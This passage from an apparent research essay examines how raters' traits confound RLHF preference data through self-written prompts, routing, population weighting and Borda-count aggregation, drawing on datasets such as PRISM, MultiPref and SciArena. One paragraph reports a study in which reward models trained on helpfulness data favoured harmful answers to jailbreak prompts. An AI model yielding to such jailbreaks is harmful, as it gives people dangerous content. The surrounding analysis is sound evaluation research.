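The domain affects the prompt through the researcher, who also chooses what to ask within that domain. Comparing biologists only with other biologists would therefore leave the path X ← A → L open. For example, a biologist who cares about methods may ask how to run an experiment and reward procedural detail, while a colleague may ask about recent trends and reward a readable overview.

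To check the votes, Zhao and colleagues gave 400 comparisons to a second expert with a closely related research background. This is a form of cross-rating, in which the label comes from someone other than the prompt's author, or from someone outside the group that would normally judge it. The second expert agreed with the original vote 82 percent of the time. When researchers judged their own comparisons again after at least two weeks, they agreed with themselves 94 percent of the time. So the individual author seems to matter, but not much among people with similar training. The check did not measure how a layperson or a researcher in another field would have voted.

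*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar website for clinicians, with 1,571 preferences from 357 users in 106 subspecialties. That averages about 15 preferences per subspecialty, too few to learn much by comparing prompts within a subspecialty. In about 20 percent of conversations, the clinician wrote follow-up messages before voting on the whole conversation. The clinician's traits could therefore affect the later responses through those messages.

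In what they call a confounder analysis, Wu and colleagues adjust for response length, headings, lists, bold text and citations. These are properties of the responses, so adjusting for them leaves the path through the clinician open.

That path is less of a problem when the votes are used to rank models, which is the purpose of both websites. Because the websites choose at random which models answer, each model gets a similar mix of people and questions, and the ranking is a fair average for that mix. But a reward model trained on the votes has to predict which answer is better for a particular prompt, including prompts from patients who never voted.

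### Why strict routing leaves two empty cells

In the lung cancer example, I supposed that general raters would choose the technical answer 40 percent of the time after the more specific prompt. The company would not know this. Its data would look like this:

| | General raters | Oncologists |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the mutation | 30% choose the technical answer | No labels |
| Prompt naming the mutation | No labels | 80% choose the technical answer |

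The 50-point gap could be entirely due to the prompt, in which case general raters would also reach 80 percent when the prompt names the mutation. It could be entirely due to expertise, in which case general raters would stay at 30 percent and oncologists would choose the technical answer 80 percent of the time after either prompt. Or oncologists might prefer technical answers only when the prompt is technical. All three explanations fit the two filled cells equally well, however many labels the company collects.

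A reward model trained on the text without the rater's identity will attribute the whole gap to the prompt. Adding the rater's identity as an input would not help, because every technical prompt is rated by an oncologist. This is a failure of overlap, and fixing it requires cross-ratings, which could come from sending a random share of prompts to the other pool of raters.

The rules for HelpSteer3-Preference create empty cells by design. Raters outside the Code pool skipped tasks that required programming, and raters outside the Multilingual pool skipped tasks that were substantially in another language. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset has no programming prompts in languages other than English. All four pools also had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the row for those subjects would be empty.

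Zhao and colleagues found that researchers voting on SciArena favoured answers whose citations supported their claims (a coefficient of 0.155) and disfavoured answers with irrelevant or contradictory citations (−0.154). On Search Arena, a general-purpose website for comparing search-assisted models, they report that supporting and irrelevant citations helped an answer about equally (0.29 and 0.27). Researchers may check citations more carefully, but the two websites also attract different questions. Without researchers voting on the general questions or the general public voting on the scientific ones, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the voters.

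The same ambiguity can arise within one dataset. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena and found that voters preferred more varied citations but fewer of them overall. Their model lets these preferences vary across 25 subjects and across question types, but it has no term for the rater. If it showed that voters preferred longer reference lists for historians' questions than for engineers' questions, it could not separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the people asking about it.

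Hwang and colleagues ran into this problem in an experiment on expertise. After the experts had judged questions from the existing list, the researchers asked five experts to write five questions each on topics they knew intimately and to judge the reports on them. The automatic score agreed with the experts' preferences in 65.0 percent of comparisons on the existing questions and 57.3 percent on the self-written ones. The researchers concluded that automatic scoring matches moderate expertise better than deep expertise. This may be right, but the questions also changed, a fifth expert joined, and a different AI system replaced one of those being compared. With only 20 existing questions and 25 self-written ones, I would not put much weight on the gap.

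### Experts and non-experts on the same responses

Asking both groups to judge the same responses fills all the cells. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, does this. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each comparison has two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain and two from general raters.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two general raters. The pairs gave different labels, counting ties, on 23.6 percent of these and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent. Chance could produce that 9.2 percent without any effect of expertise. If all four raters had the same tastes and each independently picked the better response 80 percent of the time, the pairs would still choose opposite winners on about 11 percent of the comparisons where both were unanimous. Random variation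 on this scale is plausible, since the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 percent of the full dataset.

Jha also found that three AI judges agreed with the general raters more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The two groups may have had different preferences, or the experts' labels may have been noisier. Switching from one group to the other did not change the ranking of the six models in MultiPref, although Jha estimates that a ranking of ten models would have an 86 percent chance of changing. Even when the ranking stays the same, the choice of raters can still affect a reward model, because it learns from individual comparisons.

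A study of fiction gives much clearer evidence. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, collected 10,920 judgments from 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. For each judgment, a reader compared an AI-written passage with a human-written one, both imitating the same well-known author, without knowing which was which. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI passage, and below 1 the human one.

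| AI passage and criterion | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, match to the author's style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Prompted model, quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Model fine-tuned on the author's books, match to style | 8.16 | 16.65 |
| Model fine-tuned on the author's books, quality of writing | 1.87 | 5.42 |

The groups had opposite preferences when they judged the quality of the prompted models' writing. When the AI model was fine-tuned on the author's complete works, both groups preferred its writing, the general readers by a wider margin. The effect of expertise therefore depends on the responses, and a developer who measures it on one generation of models can't assume it will be the same for the next.

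It's also unclear how much of the difference is due to skill at judging prose. The MFA-trained readers had written the human passages, although nobody judged their own, and they were much more likely than general readers to reject text that an AI detector could identify. A reader who dislikes the habits of AI prose may be noticing real faults, or may be tired of seeing those habits at work. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) groups readers by what they value in stories, and one of its two main groups consists largely of lay readers who value accessible and linguistically rich text. If tastes like these explain much of the gap, a degree is only a rough proxy for the trait that affects the ratings.

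Experts and laypeople sometimes agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and therapists rated AI answers above answers from licensed therapists. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found mixed results among five physicians and ten laypeople. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate, but they tended to trust Gemini answers more when physicians rated those as more accurate. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence that the relationship varies by model.

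### The case for routing

A company can still have good reason to use experts. If a layperson can't tell that a dose is dangerous, their label mostly records how the answer reads. A developer who wants to know whether the answer is safe needs the pharmacist's label, and hires the pharmacist for the effect of expertise on the label, which the graph shows as an arrow.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied AI replies to people who were upset or wanted advice. They examined whether a reply endorsed the user's account of events, such as who was to blame. Such an endorsement might reinforce a distorted view. Two clinically trained raters and 94 lay raters assessed replies using versions of the same checklist. Of the 30 instances of endorsement that both clinical raters identified, a majority of the lay raters caught 18.

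Lay raters also found friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style replies (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). In a larger set of about 9,000 replies, the friend-style ones contained more endorsement. A reward model trained on lay judgments of helpfulness would probably do little to discourage endorsement. However, the two clinical raters agreed only moderately about endorsement (a weighted kappa of 0.40), and the study did not measure whether it harmed anyone.

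Subject knowledge can also determine whether a person can judge at all. When three of SciArena's authors reviewed 150 votes from the site's wider community, they could not assess 17 because the content was unfamiliar. Random assignment would break the link between prompts and rater traits, but some of the resulting labels would be guesses.

Hwang and colleagues recommend raters with deep expertise for judging detailed content, and raters with more general knowledge of the field for predicting what ordinary users would think. Experts' ratings also reflect their tastes as well as their knowledge. On MedArena, clinicians gave reasons for 153 of their preferences. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and only about a fifth concerned accuracy. A company that routes medical prompts to clinicians to catch errors will also teach its reward model how much detail clinicians like.

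## Deciding whose preferences are wanted and whether the data can show them

A company that trains a reward model on clinicians' labels and sells the resulting assistant to patients has to decide whose preferences to predict. OpenAI faced this question with InstructGPT, an early RLHF assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists the groups that shaped the model's behaviour, including the raters, the researchers who wrote the raters' instructions, and the customers whose prompts went into the training data. OpenAI's researchers added that these customers did not represent everyone who used language models, and did not claim that any of the groups was the right source of preferences.

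### Three targets

Take one prompt and two responses to it. A developer might want to know how often Y1 would win among the people who write that prompt, among a whole population, or among a named group such as pharmacists. With sums over the kinds of rater, the three targets are:

- Authors: Σ P(L = 1 | X, Y1, Y2, A) × P(A | X)
- Population: Σ P(L = 1 | X, Y1, Y2, A) × P(A)
- Named group a: P(L = 1 | X, Y1, Y2, A = a)

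The first two combine the same choices with different weights. In the earlier niche-question example, the results were 75 percent for the authors and 35 percent for the public.

A company that makes pharmacy software probably wants pharmacists' preferences. The developer of a general assistant may want the author target, because the person who asked the question will read the answer. A public body deciding how a chatbot should discuss vaccines may want the population target, since the answers can affect people who would never ask.

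Anyone who chooses the population target must also specify the population. Survey researchers often use post-stratification, which reweights respondents until groups such as age bands have the same shares as in the target population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes a survey of AI users weighted to estimates of the AI-using population. Use of AI rises with education and falls with age, so weighting to all adults would have made the sample look more like non-users and added bias.

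### What self-written prompts can show

At the first turn of a conversation, with every rater under the same task instruction, labels on self-written prompts give exactly the author target, as the formula for HH-RLHF showed. Subtracting the population target leaves the error we would make by applying the labels to everyone:

error = Σ P(L = 1 | X, Y1, Y2, A) × [P(A | X) − P(A)]

With only two kinds of rater, experts and novices, this is a product of two differences:

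error = (experts' share preferring Y1 − novices' share preferring Y1) × (experts' share of the prompt's authors − experts' share of the population)

Who writes the prompts doesn't distort this average if the two groups agree, or if experts are as common among the writers as in the population.

The comparison of responses is unconfounded among people who write the same prompt. Suppose 1,000 people type the same question about an antibiotic. The model samples its responses at random, so chance determines who sees which pair. The people who see one pair are therefore similar, on average, to those who see another, and any difference in their choices beyond chance must come from the responses.

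### Consistency, unconfoundedness and overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state the conditions under which observed labels tell us what raters would choose if we assigned them the texts ourselves. They use the idea of a potential label, L(x; y1, y2), which is the label a rater would give if shown prompt x with responses y1 and y2. Each rater has a potential label for every possible combination of texts, but we see only the one for the texts they actually judged. The conditions are:

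- Consistency: the recorded label equals the rater's potential label for the texts they saw.
- Unconfoundedness: raters' potential labels are independent of which prompt and responses they saw.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Unconfoundedness fails in the medical example because raters who see answers to niche medical questions are disproportionately people who would choose jargon anyway. The remedy is to require unconfoundedness only within each group, so that among experts, for instance, raters' preferences are unrelated to which questions they ask. Positivity must then also hold within each group, a stronger condition called overlap. If both conditions hold and the dataset records who is an expert, we can estimate each group's preferences separately and then weight them to match the population whose preferences we want.

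Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's condition covers the prompt and the responses together, so it can fail because of the prompt alone. Self-written prompts cause this kind of failure at the first turn, which is why the author target can still be estimated.

Self-written prompts complicate the consistency assumption. A pharmacist with a customer waiting may choose a short answer to her own question, but prefer a longer one when she is given the same question as a paid task. Her potential label then depends on whether she wrote the prompt. "What the public would prefer on this prompt" could mean what people would choose if they needed to ask the question themselves, or what they would choose if shown somebody else's question. Cross-rating measures the second. The two may often be close, but a developer who wants the first should not assume that they are.

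### A worked example

Suppose half the raters in a pool are experts and half are novices, and the two groups write the same number of prompts. On any prompt, 80 percent of experts and 40 percent of novices prefer the more detailed of two responses. Experts write 80 percent of the technical prompts and 20 percent of the everyday ones.

| | Technical prompts | Everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who prefer the detailed response | 80% | 80% |
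| Novices who prefer the detailed response | 40% | 40% |
| Experts' share of the authors | 80% | 20% |
| Detailed response wins in the data | 72% | 48% |
| Detailed response would win in the whole pool | 60% | 60% |

The 72 percent comes from 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40, and the 48 percent from 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40. Weighting the groups equally gives 60 percent for both kinds of prompt. Nobody in this example changes their preference with the question, but an analyst who saw only the labels might conclude that technical questions call for more detail.

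The error on everyday prompts is only 12 percentage points, but it reverses the ranking. Optimisation can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, in a standard form of RLHF, the ideal trained model's probability of each response is the original probability multiplied by exp(βr) and then rescaled, where r is the response's score and β controls how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the original model writes the two responses equally often and β is 10. The trained model would write the detailed response 31 percent of the time if the scores were fitted to the 48 percent, and 98 percent of the time if they were fitted to the 60 percent.

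#### When experts and novices never write the same kind of prompt

If experts write all the technical prompts and novices write all the everyday ones, the data show that 80 percent of experts prefer the detailed response on technical prompts and 40 percent of novices prefer it on everyday ones. As under strict routing, the data include no novice labels on technical prompts and no expert labels on everyday prompts, and collecting more labels the same way would not add any. The share of novices who prefer the detailed response on technical prompts could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the population figure could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. For everyday prompts, the range is 20 to 70 percent.

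An analyst could assume that novices have the same preferences on both kinds of prompt, which gives 60 percent. The assumption is correct here because I constructed the example that way, but nothing in the data supports it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call prediction without overlap infeasible, and their simulated reward models did only slightly better than chance at it.

#### Averaging probabilities or scores

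Even when both groups have judged both kinds of prompt, averaging their Bradley-Terry score differences gives a slightly wrong estimate of the pool's preference. A score difference is a log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that Y1, the detailed response, wins divided by the probability that it loses. For experts, ln(0.8 / 0.2) is about 1.39, and for novices, ln(0.4 / 0.6) is about −0.41. The average is 0.49, and σ(0.49) is about 62 percent, but 60 percent of the pool would choose Y1.

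The discrepancy arises because σ is nonlinear. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, maximises raters' average reward only if we treat these two averages as approximately equal. The approximation gets worse as the groups' preferences diverge. In the earlier lock-picking example, the average probability was 37.5 percent, but averaging the log-odds and converting the result back to a probability gives about 26 percent.

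Le and colleagues define their adjusted preference as an average of probabilities, but they also define an average of rewards, which generally implies a different probability. To predict what share of a population would choose a response, a developer should average the probabilities first and then convert the result to a reward. Here the average probability is 0.6, so the reward is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Averaging the rewards instead gives extra weight to groups with lopsided choices. That might be desirable if lopsided choices indicate strong feelings, but the result no longer predicts how many people would choose each response.

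### How pooling prompts adds a further error

So far, I have assumed the model can look up the labels for each kind of prompt. Real reward models have to pool similar prompts, and if the features they use to do this are too coarse, they can make errors even for the author target.

Suppose the detailed response is 300 words longer than the plain one on technical prompts but only 50 words longer on everyday prompts, and that the size of this gap affects no one's choice. A reward model whose only input is the difference in length will learn that the longer response wins 72 percent of the time when it is 300 words longer and 48 percent when it is 50 words longer. It will therefore predict that adding 250 words to the detailed response on an everyday prompt raises its win rate from 48 to 72 percent. The people who write everyday prompts, mostly novices, would still choose it only 48 percent of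 the time.

The comparison was unconfounded within each prompt, but the model has stopped comparing within prompts. Large differences in length now indicate that an expert probably wrote the prompt, which opens a backdoor path:

length difference ← X ← A → L

Discarding the length information as well would leave a single average over all the labels. With equal numbers of prompts from experts and novices, that average is 60 percent, which happens to match the population. If experts wrote three times as many prompts as novices, it would be 70 percent, because pooling weights people by how much they write. This weighting matters for datasets like HH-RLHF, where a few raters produced much of the data.

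Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe when pooling works. They assume that a limited set of features, such as the prompt's topic and the response's tone and accuracy, captures everything in the texts that affects raters' choices. A model can then predict labels for new texts from old texts with the same features, as long as there is no confounding and every combination of features can occur. If professional questions nearly always receive formal answers, for example, the data contain little information about informal answers to professional questions.

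A model that uses more detail from the prompt can distinguish technical from everyday questions, so its predictions should be closer to the correct 72 and 48 percent. That reduces the error for authors, but it won't bring the predictions any closer to the population's 60 percent.

### Deployed users write their own prompts too

A developer might object that this confounding is not a problem. Users of an assistant also write their own prompts, so the people who ask niche medical questions will mostly be people who like technical answers. On this view, there is no reason to adjust the labels towards the preferences of a public that will never read those answers.

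Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, make a related case for collecting labels from users themselves. They argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, especially as prompts spread into subjects that hired raters know little about. ChatGPT sometimes collects such labels by showing a user two responses to their query and asking which they prefer.

I think the objection is right in principle. If the aim is to satisfy whoever typed the prompt, the author target is the natural choice, and weighting everyone equally would make the assistant worse at satisfying that person. But the target is then the preferences of users who write a prompt, and the data show the preferences of raters who write it. These preferences match if P(A | X) is the same in both groups. By Bayes' rule, P(A | X) is proportional to P(X | A) × P(A), so it depends on how common each kind of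 person is and how often they write that kind of prompt.

Suppose that 10 percent of the deployed model's users are experts, compared with half of the raters, and that each group writes the same mix of technical and everyday prompts as before. Experts then write about 31 percent of users' technical prompts and about 3 percent of the everyday ones.

| Detailed response wins among | Technical prompts | Everyday prompts |
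|---|---|---|
| Raters who write the prompts | 72% | 48% |
| Users who write the prompts | 52% | 41% |
| All users | 44% | 44% |

The reward model would greatly overstate users' preference for detail on technical prompts, even though raters and users both write their own prompts. Weighting all users equally would understate that preference and rank the plain response first. The developer needs the middle row, which requires labels from both groups and an estimate of which prompts each group writes in deployment.

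#### When raters resemble users

Labels from the product's own users come closest to meeting this condition, if the users who answer comparison requests resemble those who ignore them. Users may also answer carelessly. To detect this, Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. They expect attentive users to favour the stronger model more often, while careless users choose it about half the time. Their method estimates each user's attentiveness from these choices and discards the labels of users who appear careless, which can introduce a new bias.

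In their analysis and experiments, they assume that the stronger model's average win rate is the same for every user's prompts. They suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account when this assumption is false. However, their model of behaviour also assumes that all attentive users have the same probability of preferring a response. They interpret this probability as the share of the whole human population that prefers the response, although each user judges only responses to their own prompts.

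Suppose that in the worked example, the stronger model writes the detailed responses. It wins 60 percent of comparisons overall, so under the method, attentive users should choose it about 60 percent of the time. Experts choose it 80 percent of the time and would be classified as attentive. Novices choose it 40 percent of the time, less than random clicking would produce, so the method would classify them as careless and discard their labels, even though they all read both responses carefully. The remaining data would favour detail 80 percent of the time.

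A match between raters and users can also disappear over time. Among ChatGPT users whose names OpenAI could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the user base is still becoming more global and diverse, and that people are using ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks. Both P(A) and P(X | A) may therefore have changed since a given set of labels was collected.

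Even with a perfect match, the developer still has to decide whether the author target is the right one. If authors prefer sycophantic answers, the target will correctly reflect that preference, whether or not the developer should reward it. The answer may also affect people who did not write the prompt, such as an employee who receives a dismissal letter that a manager drafted with the assistant.

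#### Weighting people without weighting topics

HUMAINE, a project by Prolific, which recruits research participants, is an example of population weighting when people choose their own topics. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous models and then compared the models. The researchers estimated how preferences varied with age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to census data.

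Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth.

Older people may like different answers to the same question, or they may ask different questions, on which other models do better. Both matter for a leaderboard meant to show how satisfied members of the public would be using each model for their own purposes. But a reward model has to predict preferences on a given prompt, and the census weights do not adjust for who chose each topic. Conversations about health, for example, still come from the people who wanted to talk about health. OpenAI also publishes data on how ChatGPT topics vary with users' age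 and with whether their first names are typically masculine or feminine, which could help a developer estimate which users write about which topics.

Petrova and colleagues' approach resembles multilevel regression and poststratification, in which researchers model how answers depend on people's traits and then average the predictions using the population's known mix of traits. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) points out that the method relies on the untestable assumption that, among people with the same recorded traits, being in the sample is unrelated to the answer they would give. A 60-year-old who does paid tasks online may be more comfortable with computers than other 60-year-olds of the same ethnicity and politics, and the weights would not correct for that. HUMAINE also averages the demographic effects on the score scale before calculating win rates, so its results can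 differ slightly from the share of the public that would choose each model.

### Disagreement without confounding

Random assignment removes confounding but not disagreement among raters. If the company in the worked example assigned every prompt to a rater at random, the detailed response would win 60 percent of the time on both kinds of prompt, but experts and novices would disagree as much as before.

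*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends treating disagreement as information, for instance by modelling labels as the choices of several hidden types of user. With random assignment and several labels per rater, fitting such a model could reveal that one type chooses the more detailed response 80 percent of the time and another 40 percent.

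#### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity, the task instruction, or the day of the week. An unrecorded confounder is one kind of hidden context, but hidden context does not have to affect the prompt.

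A Bradley-Terry reward model provably combines disagreeing raters' preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other responses to the same prompt. The proof applies to an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Training reaches its optimum when, for every response y, the predicted average win rate equals the observed one:

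Borda(y) = average over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher score must also have a higher Borda count.

This ranking can differ from one based on the average value raters place on each response. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of rater who judge summaries of different lengths. I calculated the Borda counts from their scores, leaving out comparisons of a summary with itself.

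| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who love long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Raters who love short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Raters who slightly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average score but wins the Borda count, because two of the three groups mildly prefer it to each alternative. The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer samples. In another example, increasing a third response's share of the samples from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two.

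Many developers take a majority vote among several raters before training, which changes the rule again. Halpern and colleagues show that the model then ranks responses by how many others they beat in head-to-head majority votes. Voting also changes the recorded shares. If three random raters judged each pair in the worked example, the majority would favour the detailed response about 65 percent of the time, although only 60 percent of individuals prefer it.

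Training on preference data can override a minority's strong preferences even without confounding. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If 80 percent of customers lose one unit of value from reading about the grant and the other 20 percent gain ten, mentioning it adds 1.2 units per customer on average, even though four in five customers prefer a response that leaves it out. Assigning prompts at random would not change this. Reweighting would help only if the developer wanted to serve a population with more low-income students than the customer base.

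Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average value when hidden context adds independent variation with the same distribution to every response's value, subject to a mild condition on that distribution. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet the same-distribution requirement because income matters far more for one response than for the other. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

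#### When both problems occur together

Halpern and colleagues define the win rates in the Borda count by drawing raters at random from the target population. When raters write their own prompts, the only voters on each prompt are the people who wrote it. The theorem still describes how an ideal reward model ranks the responses, but the ranking is based on those people's votes. A developer who wants the population's Borda count has to correct the mix of voters first, and the responses will still be ranked by Borda count after that correction.

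HH-RLHF is a harder case. Siththaranjan and colleagues treated its task instruction as hidden context and tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness half of the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4 percent of the jailbreaks, compared with 3.7 percent for a model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1 percent for one trained on both.

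They explain the middle figure by the Borda count, but the theorem does not quite apply. It assumes that hidden context has the same distribution in every comparison, whereas the two instructions in HH-RLHF do not overlap. The compromise must therefore come largely from how the model generalises between different prompts, as in the example with response length.

Information about raters makes some of these problems easier to solve. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer cannot learn the average reward across kinds of rater from anonymous labels, but can get closer to it by pairing each label with another from the same person. This requires no other information about the person, so even an arbitrary rater number in each row of a dataset would be useful.

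## Measuring how far raters shape prompts and labels

When the labels from people who wrote a prompt are applied to everyone, the error depends on how differently types of rater choose between responses, and on how much the mix of types who write that prompt differs from the mix in the population. An auditor can estimate both from data that identifies the raters. Finding out whether a reward model has learned from these differences requires a separate test.

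### From traits to prompts

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. They asked each participant for six conversations (two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial in the participant's community). The participant wrote an opening message and rated up to four responses from different models, using a slider that recorded scores from 1 to 100. A number links each rating to the participant's survey answers.

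Asking every rater for the same mix of conversations helps an auditor because, unlike in HH-RLHF, raters' traits should have little effect on which instruction they work under.

To find out whether traits predicted topics, Kirk and colleagues grouped opening messages with similar meanings into 22 topics, which covered about 70 percent of the messages. For each topic, they ran a linear regression that predicted whether a message belonged to it from the writer's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, and from the type of conversation. A trait's coefficient is the change in probability when the writer belongs to one group rather than a reference group, such as women rather than men, with the other variables held fixed. The standard errors allowed for correlation among each person's six messages.

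With the type of conversation controlled, 11 percent of the coefficients were significant at the 99 percent level. Chance would produce about 1 percent, so raters' traits did affect their prompts. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. The instruction had a broader effect, since every topic except climate change was significantly associated with the type of conversation.

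The number of significant coefficients is a poor measure of strength, because a larger sample would produce more of them even if nobody behaved differently. A more useful measure, which the researchers also plot, is a group's share of the messages on a topic divided by its expected share. Suppose women write half of all messages but 60 percent of those on one topic, a ratio of 1.2. If 70 percent of women and 50 percent of men would choose Y1, it will win 62 percent of comparisons rated by the people who wrote those messages, compared with 60 percent in a population with equal numbers of women and men, an error of 2 percentage points. In the earlier example, the ratio for experts on technical prompts was 1.6 and the groups' choices differed by 40 points, which produced an error of 12 points.

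PRISM's regressions may miss the rater traits that most affect prompts, because they include only demographic ones. A pharmacist's training, for example, probably predicts her questions better than her age or religion does. The survey also covered education, employment and personal values, so an auditor could add these to the regressions.

#### How much overlap PRISM has

Kirk and colleagues tested whether different kinds of people wrote the same prompts. They searched for sets of nearly identical opening messages by at least two people, and compared the diversity of each set's writers with that of a random group of the same size. They measured diversity by entropy, which is zero when everyone in a group shares a trait and rises as the group becomes more evenly mixed, and combined the results for gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region. In 84 percent of the sets, diversity was within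 or above the range expected under random sampling. For example, religious people wrote half of the 14 messages about whether God exists, and nonreligious people wrote the rest.

This is a weak test of whether traits affect prompts. The 273 sets average fewer than four messages, and a few people drawn at random are often alike, so even a set of very similar authors may not look unusual. Many sets would pass even if traits had a moderate effect. Among the exceptions, the messages about gun laws came only from the United States, mostly from White participants, and those about Brexit and Scottish independence came from White participants in Britain. We have almost no evidence about what other people would prefer on such questions.

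The sets also contain only about 13 percent of the messages in the dataset, or about 1,030 at an average of 3.8 per set. The other 87 percent have no close match from another person. The paper reports the share of prompts in the sets as 3.4 percent, but that is the number of sets divided by the number of prompts. Under the strictest definition of a match, the three largest sets are all greetings.

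PRISM therefore has reasonable overlap for broad topics, because varied people wrote about each one, but very little for individual questions. An analyst comparing groups will usually have to pool different questions on a topic and assume that the differences between those questions don't affect the comparison.

### From traits to labels

A group's ratings of a model depend on both the group's preferences and the questions its members ask. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking about aliens more often than women do, when GPT-4 might do badly on that subject. Men would then appear to like GPT-4 less, even if both groups would judge any given answer the same way.

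To reduce this problem, the researchers compared models using only the 1,246 participants who had equal numbers of each type of conversation. This balances the instructions but not the topics or the individual questions. In these data, the small open model Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia.

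These changes may be mostly noise. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova list about 6 percent of PRISM's participants under Africa and 5 percent under Asia, fewer than 100 people each. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, they could barely tell the ten best models apart.

The same difficulty affects PRISM's experiment on who gets to choose a model. PRISM took the model that a sample of participants rated highest and calculated how satisfied other people would be with it. Models chosen by samples of men tended to satisfy other people less than models chosen by representative samples. This result matters to anyone choosing one model for a whole population, but it doesn't show that men and women want different answers to the same question, because everyone rated responses to their own prompts.

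#### Comparing groups within a topic

An auditor can get a better estimate by comparing groups on the same topic and model. Kirk and colleagues did this for men and women, the largest demographic groups, but warned that many of the comparisons involved few people. The data cover 22 topics and 21 models, which makes 462 combinations. The topic on wars around the world, for example, has 84 opening messages. Each message received nearly four responses, so a typical model answered about 15 of them, perhaps seven or eight from each gender. With groups this small, one participant who disliked a response could noticeably change the average.

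Even a large sample would leave some confounding. Two people who both ask about abortion may want different things, such as the law in their country or an argument for their own side, so the model's answers will differ. Holding the topic fixed removes only the confounding that comes from raters' choice of topic.

#### Different people, identical text

Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which different participants typed the same message and received the same response. The highest and lowest scores in each case differed by 35.4 points on average. Three people who asked whether God exists received the one-word answer "yes" and scored it 71, 17 and 17.

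To check how precisely participants used the slider, the researchers also examined 44 cases in which one participant had scored identical responses, usually because two related models had answered the same message in the same words. The two scores differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median difference of 1, so imprecise use of the slider explains little of the gap between participants. But participants generally saw the identical responses side by side and could match the scores deliberately, so this comparison doesn't show how consistent they would be a week later.

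The 35-point gap is also better evidence of a difference in scores than in labels, because some people may simply use higher numbers. If one participant gives every response 20 points more than another does, their scores differ but their choices are the same. Kirk and colleagues point out that the data cannot separate such differences in scale use from genuine dissatisfaction with all the models. They found, however, that adjusting for each person's use of the scale left the ranking of models essentially unchanged.

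To compare labels directly, we need two people who judged the same two responses to the same prompt. PRISM can provide few such cases. Suppose two people type the same message, each sees responses from four of the 21 models, and every model always gives the same answer. The two sets of four would share at least two models only about 15 percent of the time. Real models vary their wording, so exact matches are even rarer.

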